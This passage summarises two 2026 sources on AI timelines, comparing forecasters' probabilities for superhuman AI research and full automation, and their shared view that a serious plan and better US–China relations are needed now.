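*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that a good plan has to work whether one arrives then or later. People with very different timelines can agree on this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that runaway progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both still think the risk is high enough to need a serious plan now, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a global treaty.
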